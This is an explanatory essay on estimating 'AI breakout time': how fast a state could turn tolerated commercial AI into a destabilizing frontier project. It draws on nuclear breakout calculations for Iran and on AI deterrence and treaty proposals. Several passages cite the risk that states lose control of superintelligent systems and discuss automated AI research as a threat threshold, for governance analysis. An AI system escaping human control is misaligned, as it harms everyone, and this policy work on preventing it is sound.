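# AI breakout time: how quickly tolerated civilian AI could be turned into a frontier project

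## What breakout time means and why AI deterrence needs it

AI breakout time is the time a state would need to turn AI work that its rivals accept into a project they would try to stop. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the shortest time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. AI governance researchers adopted it because computing raises a similar worry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and training a model to enrichment, but acknowledges that the comparison is inexact.

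Suppose that two rival powers, such as the United States and China, tolerate each other's commercial AI, including the chatbots and coding assistants, the data centers that run them and the companies that build them. One government then decides to use its industry in a bid for dominance. Breakout time is how long it would need to turn that industry into a frontier project, and so roughly how long its rival has to notice and respond. A year would probably be enough for the rival to find out what is happening, debate it and act. A week probably would not, in which case it may have been a mistake to tolerate so large an industry. An estimate of breakout time therefore helps determine whether such rivals can let civilian AI grow freely or have to cap its size.

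### Training, inference and the size of a run

An AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets or changes the weights. Inference runs a finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer, without changing them. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that both use the same chips, so a company that gives more chips to one has fewer for the other. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of national competition in AI, estimates that training has recently used nearly 70% of AI data center capacity, which would leave about 30% for inference, and forecasts a shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. The 70% figure is rough, but if the forecast is right, a growing share of the world's AI chips will be used for inference, which is the use rivals are most likely to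 tolerate.

A developer can train an existing model further instead of starting from nothing. This continued training uses either more data or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines how its weights change. The draft treaty definitions in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* classify all training of models that predate the treaty as continued training, under the name "post-training".

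Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The largest runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025, performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Because data centers hold many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half its peak speed performs 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would take about 116 days to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If continued training of an existing model needed only a tenth as many operations (an illustrative assumption), the same cluster would finish in under 12 days.

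A state without such a cluster would first have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest frontier data center build so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center allows 12 months. A state with a large commercial industry can skip that stage, because its companies have already built the data centers and filled them with chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion for 2026 alone, about 2% of US GDP.

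### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for restraining rivals while commercial AI continues is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. MAIM is a deterrence regime, meaning an agreed or tacit arrangement in which states refrain from certain AI projects because rivals would respond to them.

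MAIM rests on the premise that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on assurances that it would refrain. Or the state might lose control of the system, which would harm its allies too. Either prospect gives other states a motive to sabotage the project before it succeeds. MAIM is meant to make their response more orderly through warnings and inspections, so that they do not act in panic on bad intelligence.

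MAIM is meant to deter destabilizing projects, which are AI efforts that rivals believe could give their owner a decisive advantage or escape control, and that rivals would act to stop. The leading example is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labor, and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from research in which people use AI as an aid.

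The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, sets out the threatened actions in order of escalation in its critique *Refining MAIM* (2025). These run from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state escalates only as far as it must, and each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

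The deterrence strategy allows all AI work short of a destabilizing project to continue. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which summarizes the strategy, recommends that the United States combine deterrence with domestic competitiveness in AI and tighter control over who obtains advanced chips. A government that followed this advice would expand its own AI industry as fast as it could, and it could hardly object to a rival doing the same. Tolerated activity is AI work that rivals accept and do not threaten, such as serving existing models to customers.

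The same summary warns that a destabilizing project will "provoke retaliation", which is misleading. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM works by preemption, meaning that a rival disrupts the project because it looks like an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. This difference matters a great deal for timing. A nuclear power can retaliate hours or days after absorbing a first strike, and the threat of that retaliation still deters. But sabotage has to happen before the project delivers a decisive advantage, because after that it is too late and the project's owner may be able to block it.

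### Why the line must be slow to cross

A deterrence regime needs a line between tolerated and destabilizing work. Without one, a government cannot know which of its projects will draw an attack, and its rival cannot say when an attack is warranted. According to MIRI, a state should be unable to reach the unwanted result without crossing the line, and rivals should be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

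A line could pass all three tests and still fail if crossing it leaves rivals too little time to respond before the danger arrives. MIRI's essay raises this objection to using fully automated research as the line. It argues that a state could turn autonomous software development, which counts as acceptable use, into something like a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal after only a very short "breakout", and that rivals would therefore have to monitor more precisely and react faster than seems feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, not the days to weeks that the critics fear. They add that if this did prove too little time, inspections would let states enforce an earlier line. IAPS's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also sets out the case that AI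 progress, though fast by historical standards, will probably be slow enough for China to notice and respond to an American project.

Both sides are forecasting only how long the recursion itself would take, which nobody has yet observed from start to finish, and counting opinions will not settle their disagreement. A state that starts from an ordinary commercial industry may first have to redirect chips, improve a model and gather staff, and a rival can use those weeks or months as well. The more of that preparation commercial firms have already done for their own reasons, the less the state has left to do, and in the extreme case only the recursion remains.

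Treaties that limit AI development can face the same problem as MAIM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people keep the AI applications they already have. Those applications need chips and finished models, so a signatory that decided to break the agreement would already have some of what it needed for a frontier project.

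### Four times and how they relate

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, stability requires that states be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one country can break out. Four definitions are needed to apply this condition.

- **Breakout time** runs from a state's decision to leave the tolerated regime until its project reaches the agreed danger threshold.
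- **Detection delay** runs from the same decision until a rival knows of it with enough confidence to act.
- **Warning time** is breakout time minus detection delay.
- **Response time** is what the rival needs to decide on a response and to carry it out.

Warning time is adequate when it is longer than response time. The clock starts when a state decides to break out, which may be well before the first visible step. The detection delay lasts until a rival government would act on its suspicions. Barnett and Scher mainly have secret projects in mind, but a state could also break out openly. Its rival's detection delay would then be close to zero, and nearly all of the breakout time would be warning time.

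With invented numbers, a breakout by State A might look like this to State B:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A decides to leave the tolerated regime |
| 60 | State B knows this with enough confidence to act |
| 90 | State B settles on a response |
| 135 | State B has carried the response out |
| 180 | State A's project would reach the danger threshold |

If State A's breakout time is 180 days and State B takes 60 days to detect the project, State B has 120 days of warning. It needs 75 days to respond (30 to decide and 45 to act), so it finishes with 45 days to spare. If State A instead starts with a better commercial model that cuts its breakout time to 120 days, and nothing else changes, State B has only 60 days of warning and its response comes 15 days late. With these delays, State B can complete its response only if breakout takes at least 135 days. If breakout took less than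 60 days, State B would learn of the project only after it had succeeded.

Gan builds the same comparison into a model of a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower breaks the agreement, the leader responds by restarting its own development, whereas MAIM calls for disrupting the rival's. The leader must still act in time, so the detection delay plus the restart delay has to be shorter than the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. Estimates of that time go out of date in the model because Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that breaks the agreement at the outset needs 12 months to catch up, one that waits a year needs 8.6, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. Detection after ten months would leave two months for a response in the first case and none in the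 others. The inputs are assumptions rather than measurements of any actual country, but any growth in the chips available for a breakout would shorten the time needed.

Detection delay is the hardest of the four to treat as a single number. Critics of MAIM doubt that states can see enough of each other's AI work (for example, Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). Gan models detection as a probability. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery within 12 months is just enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A regime may therefore deter a government that weighs its chances yet fail to stop one that does not, so an analyst has to say whether a given warning time is meant to deter cheating or to stop it.

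States can shorten detection delay through monitoring. Barnett and Scher suggest that they could also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Dismantling these facilities is expensive because they also serve civilian customers, and how much it would help depends on which resources limit the speed of a breakout.

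Four kinds of resource matter most. The first is data centers, which supply the chips. Convertible compute is the part of the tolerated chip stock that could be working on the new project within a stated time. The second is existing commercial models, which the project could train further. Barnett and Scher warn that if a small amount of further training were enough to reach a dangerous capability, other states might get very little warning. The third is AI labor, meaning existing models put to work on AI research, which could shorten breakout even where chips are scarce. For that reason, Barnett and Scher consider whether countries might have to delete their most capable systems and return to weaker ones, though they expect this to be difficult to verify. The fourth is human researchers, whose importance is the most likely to change. Barnett and Scher ask whether control over experts could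 restrain a breakout, and allow that AI may at some point make most of them unnecessary.

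## How breakout time is calculated for nuclear programs

Nuclear analysts calculate breakout time by estimating how much enrichment work a state would need to produce one weapon's worth of uranium, then dividing that by the amount of work the state's machines can do in a year. American negotiators used this calculation to set terms for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, so Iran's program is a useful example. These estimates cover only the time needed to produce the uranium, and the state may need much longer to build a usable weapon.

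### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors typically need less than 5% and weapons about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons.

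A centrifuge plant splits its feed into a richer product and a depleted remainder, the tails. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both the mass of material and the degree of separation. For masses F of feed, P of product and T of tails, each with its own fraction x of uranium-235, the formula is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

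Enrichment conserves uranium, so an analyst who knows the mass of the product and the enrichment levels of the feed, product and tails can calculate the mass of feed and the separative work units (SWU) required. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity calculates that producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 40 kg of 3.67% enriched feed and 40 SWU if the tails contain 1.5% uranium-235.

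Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20% has four. Reaching 20% therefore takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). A state that holds low-enriched uranium for its reactors has already done much of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, quoted in FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), call such a stock "stored enrichment work."

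The calculation also needs an end point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), this is 25 kg of uranium-235, which allows for losses in manufacturing.

### A worked calculation

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did the calculation for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, as negotiators were closing in on the 2015 agreement. Enriching natural uranium into one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1, each of which performed 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate:

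9,000 machines × 1 SWU a year = 9,000 SWU a year

5,000 SWU ÷ 9,000 SWU a year = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months

At 0.75 SWU per machine, the answer would be nearly nine months. But Iran also held 7.5 to 8 tons of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5%, and with that as feed the time fell to three months. Heinonen gave figures for other sizes of plant as well:

| IR-1 centrifuges | From natural uranium | With a stock of 3.5% uranium |
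|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in early 2015) | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 (all those installed) | about 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 6,500 (reported draft terms) | about 9 months | 7–8 months, with the stock cut to 500 kg |

A civilian enrichment industry large enough to fuel a power reactor almost automatically has a short breakout time. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, a year's fuel for Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, takes about 100,000 SWU, which would have occupied 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges for more than ten years. A plant large enough to supply the reactor could do the enrichment work for a bomb in about 18 days. Russia was supplying all of Bushehr's fuel under a ten-year contract, so Iran had no immediate need for such a plant. That made it easier to ask Iran to accept a small industry.

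### From a one-year target to limits on Iran

Iran's breakout time was about two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reports that Secretary of State John Kerry told senators in April 2014 that the administration wanted a breakout time of more than a year but might settle for six to 12 months. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under Obama, later explained that a year was meant to allow time for an international response.

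The resulting agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), restricted the number of centrifuges, their efficiency, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level. According to JINSA (2022), a Washington security institute, these four factors determine breakout time.

The number of centrifuges needed can be calculated from the enrichment work a bomb requires. If a bomb takes 5,000 separative work units (SWU) and an IR-1 centrifuge performs about 1 SWU a year, about 5,000 IR-1s could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* reports that the JCPOA allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of its 6,104 installed IR-1s for ten years. The deal also limited the use of more efficient models, since a few of those could replace many IR-1s.

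Capping centrifuges would have achieved little if Iran had kept its tons of low-enriched uranium, so the JCPOA also limited the stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride for 15 years. In strategicsimplicity's simplified model, Iran needs about 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium to make 25 kg at 90%. It starts with 300 kg and an annual capacity of 5,000 separative work units (SWU), and each month it adds two cascades (linked groups) of about 170 centrifuges each. Producing the missing 700 kg takes seven months. Enriching the whole stock to 90% takes almost two more, and rearranging the centrifuges brings the total closer to a year.

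As well as limiting the weight of Iran's stockpile, the JCPOA barred Iran from enriching above 3.67% for 15 years, because 300 kg of gas enriched to 20% would have been more than enough for a bomb after further enrichment. In 2013 Iran held about 200 kg at that level, which was nearly enough.

The same reasoning gives the plant size for any other target breakout time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimates that Iran, with its uranium stock held at 300 kg, would need about 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity to break out in four weeks instead of 12 months. The same reasoning could in principle give a cap on AI chips.

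The one-year figure was uncertain. A Washington Institute analysis noted that remarks by Iran's nuclear chief implied about 1.3 SWU per IR-1, which would have shortened breakout time to seven or eight months. Analysts also had to guess how fast Iran could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break and how much uranium it would waste. The United States could at least test how the machines performed, because it had its own cascade of IR-1s, according to press reports cited by the Arms Control Association.

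### How the estimate shrank

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and from mid-2019 Iran exceeded its limits step by step. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* gives one early estimate, which combined IAEA data on Iran's centrifuges and uranium with computer simulations of a breakout. The Congressional Research Service collects the later official figures.

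| Period | Breakout time | Who made or reported the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| JCPOA in force | about 12 months | Obama administration |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) | Institute for Science and International Security |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | State Department official |
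| May 2025 | probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

By May 2025 Iran had about 18,000 centrifuges running and 408.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, according to the monitoring website Iran Watch. Enriching that stock to weapons grade would have taken little further work.

Returning to the JCPOA's limits would not have restored the old breakout time. State Department officials said it would have been less than a year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. strategicsimplicity tests this by assuming that Iran can install six cascades a month, with machines that each perform about 6 SWU a year. Breakout then takes only four to five months from the JCPOA's limits, and six or seven months from a ban on all centrifuges and all enriched uranium. These results assume that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly, which outsiders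 cannot confirm. Still, the model shows that any cap on existing equipment is less effective against a state that can rebuild quickly.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began a second campaign in February 2026. After the first strikes, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon, according to The Express Tribune (2026). No comparably firm estimate exists for producing the uranium alone. A July 2026 Congressional Research Service update, summarized by Legis1, still described the effect of both rounds of strikes as unclear, though American and Iranian officials said that Iran had not resumed enrichment in 2026.

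The missing information is mostly about the uranium stockpile. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg enriched to 60% dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites by mid-November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material.

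Iran Watch's scenarios indicate how much breakout time depends on these unknowns. They assume a plant of 3,132 advanced centrifuges making fuel for five weapons, each with somewhat less uranium than the IAEA's quantity. The plant needs 15 days if it starts with uranium enriched to 60%, and 496 days if it starts with natural uranium. Neither figure includes the time to build the plant and install the centrifuges.

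### How quickly inspectors aim to detect a diversion

Conversion time is the IAEA's term for how long a state would need to turn a given kind of nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built the facilities and tested the other components. The IAEA bases its detection goals on conversion time, and those goals determine how often inspectors visit. IAEA guidance from 2001 says that detection time should roughly match conversion time.

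| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself longer where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

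If detection takes as long as conversion, warning time is zero. For metal, a state could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month detection goal expired, so warning time is negative. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) objects that the goals therefore leave no time for diplomacy, and adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required. The goals may still deter a government that fears exposure.

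The JCPOA's one-year target allowed time for a response. Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice an open violation within about two weeks, and its board to need another week or two to act. If Iran concealed the work, the first environmental samples would take at least two months and confirmation at least one more. Those three months equal the entire breakout time before 2013. A full year would leave up to nine months to respond. But Heinonen estimated breakout under the draft terms at seven to eight months with a reduced stock, and expected only three or four months to remain for action.

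### What the number leaves out

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium gas must still turn it into metal, shape the core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. When the JCPOA talks ended, US intelligence thought that Iran would need about a year to build the weapon itself and could do that work while enriching uranium. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated about two years, and General Mark Milley testified in 2023 that it would take "several months". The Arms Control Association argues that a single untested bomb would be a poor deterrent. A state that wanted several bombs would need more uranium and time. The one-week estimates of 2022 and 2025 therefore did not mean that Iran was a week from a usable arsenal.

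The published estimate could be too long if Iran had secret plants. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use facilities it had declared to inspectors, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use a covert plant. Heinonen called this route a "sneak-out" and distinguished it from a "creep-out", in which a state exceeds its limits so slowly that no single step seems worth a crisis.

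Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes nuclear latency, a country's underlying capacity to build weapons, as a spectrum of technologies and skills. Iran moved far along this spectrum without deciding to build a bomb, as far as US intelligence could tell. Its breakout time had fallen below a week by 2025, but that year's public US intelligence assessment still stated that Iran was not building one.

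Specialists disagree about whether such a partial measure should have guided policy. Common Dreams called it "arbitrary and highly political". The Arms Control Association valued the JCPOA's limits but warned that a fixation on breakout could help justify a military strike by suggesting that others must act before a state has enough material. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the measure was a useful way to quantify negotiating goals, but conceded that it also helped win support for the deal. The official's defense is persuasive when breakout time is used only to compare limits on one set of declared plants, where the effect of a change in machines or uranium can be calculated. It is much weaker when breakout time is used to predict when a country will have a weapon.

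### What the method requires

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic", because mutual vulnerability gives nuclear powers a reason for restraint that may be missing in an AI race. Applying the method to AI requires three inputs.

The first is a measurable threshold. Inspectors can weigh 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and two analysts who adopt that figure are estimating the same thing. The figure is a convention, though, and Cochran cites an earlier argument that it should be about eight times smaller, which would shorten a one-year breakout time to about six or seven weeks.

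The method also requires machines and material that can be counted. Inspectors counted Iran's until 2025, and without their count, estimates have ranged from weeks to more than a year.

Finally, analysts need a known conversion rate to turn the count into time. They had more than a decade of operating records for the IR-1. They had far fewer records for Iran's advanced centrifuges, and their estimates became less precise as Iran installed more of them.

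## Deciding what counts as a destabilizing project

AI breakout has no agreed end point like the 25 kg of uranium-235 that nuclear analysts use. It could count as complete when a state finishes a training run above a certain number of FLOP, when one of its models reaches a certain capability, or when its lead over a rival reaches a certain length. The choice can change the estimated breakout time from hours to months, even for the same data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) leaves the question open and classes defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, meaning one with ambiguous requirements and no final solution.

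### A limit on training compute

A FLOP limit is the easiest kind to measure. Developers can estimate the size of a run before it starts, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the total. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a model's capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model.

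The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains three such limits. The last column gives the time 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at half their peak speed.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 3 minutes |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban | 33 minutes |
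| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | under 6 hours |

These times make 10²⁴ FLOP useless as the end point of a breakout estimate, because no rival could respond within six hours. MIRI set the ban below the level at which it expects danger, to leave a buffer, and did not intend it as an end point. An analyst therefore needs two thresholds, one where tolerated activity ends and a higher one where the danger begins.

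Under the draft, inspectors from the United States and China must approve each monitored run in person and check that it uses only techniques on an agreed list. People may keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable, but Scher and colleagues think states could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10²³ FLOP limit.

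MIRI sets the figures this low mainly because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but that error does not translate directly into what the model can do, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model than it does now. The monitoring limit is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it.

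The largest training runs now use about a thousand times as much computation as the ban's limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites October 2026 New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *My picture of the present in AI* shows the arithmetic behind such estimates. About 200,000 H100s, working in a low-precision number format at 40% of their peak speed, would perform that many operations in three months. The estimate depends on guesses about how many chips the company used and for how long.

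When MIRI posted its reasoning on the web forum LessWrong, a reader warned that policymakers might dismiss the 10²⁴ FLOP limit as too strict. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10²⁶. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen those figures for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed and said it had focused on the safety analysis, which it hoped current regulators would also use. This explains why the figures differ but does not show that 10²⁴ is right, and MIRI concedes that any figure is a gamble. Another reader thought 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so this reader wanted a plan that did not depend on one.

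FLOP totals also track capability only loosely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because further training of an existing model brought better returns than a larger initial run. Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest may have taken more. Even so, 10²⁶ is a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends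 compute thresholds only as one of the best available ways to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny.

### How better algorithms move the limit

Algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, shortens breakout time even if a state adds no chips. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds in a year, a training run that would have taken 116 days takes 39.

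Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by measuring how quickly the smallest training run needed to reach each level of benchmark performance has shrunk. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought sixtyfold was too high but threefold too low.

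| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 116-day run, one year later | Time until a 10²⁷ FLOP capability needs only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI, low end) | 58 days | 10 years |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 39 days | 6.3 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 12 days | 3 years |
| 50× (Epoch AI, high end) | 2 days | 1.8 years |
| 60× (MIRI, high estimate) | 2 days | 1.7 years |

The range is wide because the data are poor. Companies seldom publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top score on any benchmark, so few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Most studies also leave out much of the progress in post-training. An analyst should therefore calculate breakout time at several rates, and tenfold is a reasonable middle case.

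These rates describe how much easier it becomes to repeat what someone has already done, but a breakout project may need to do something new. Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. A state could use distillation to catch up with a rival's model, but it is less clear how much distillation would help a state that already had the best model and wanted a better one.

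The gains may also depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for larger runs, a cap on run size would also slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach 10²³ FLOP.

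Finke points out that a FLOP limit alone would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving under the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore combine their limits with a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. They worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress as well as its average rate. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery could shorten breakout time in a way that could not be predicted from the trend.

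The price per AI answer measures the cost of inference, which falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, as well as when algorithms improve. Falling prices are therefore an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, though people often cite them as evidence of it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year. It estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for about a threefold drop a year, after looking only at open models to remove the effect of competition and dividing out cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's range for the fall in inference cost is far wider, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the level of performance.

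Training compute and inference prices can move in opposite directions, because a developer can spend more on training a small model so that it is cheap to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures, which imply that requirements halve every six to eight months. One of them, the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*, comes from inference prices, so it does not confirm an estimate of training compute. Inference prices still matter for breakout because they affect how many AI researchers a state can afford to run.

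### A capability

A capability threshold is closer to what rivals fear. For MAIM, the obvious candidate is fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

An analyst could turn this into a test by requiring a model to complete a set of research projects without help. But rivals can test only a model that already exists, so they could not use the results to decide in advance which training run to stop. MIRI also notes that evaluators may fail to elicit everything a model can do, and that test results may not carry over to real work. Automation is also gradual, so two governments could study the same laboratory and disagree about whether its human researchers still mattered.

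Companies are also trying to reach this threshold as part of their ordinary business. OpenAI has said it plans to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If a company gets there, its government will have crossed the line without deciding to break out, and rivals who rely on breakout time will have had no warning. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes capability thresholds that an international body would adjust over time. That would keep the tests up to date, but each adjustment would change the end point of every breakout estimate and give rivals something new to dispute.

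### A lead over the rival

MAIM can also be read as a rule about relative position. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but do not say how large. Analysts usually measure a lead by how much earlier one side reached a given level of performance. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar gap in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

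Governments can calculate such a lead from public models without inspecting data centers. But they may miss models that a company has built and not released, which are the ones a breakout project would start from. A lead is also a poor measure of dangers that do not depend on who is ahead. For example, two equally advanced states could each lose control of an AI system.

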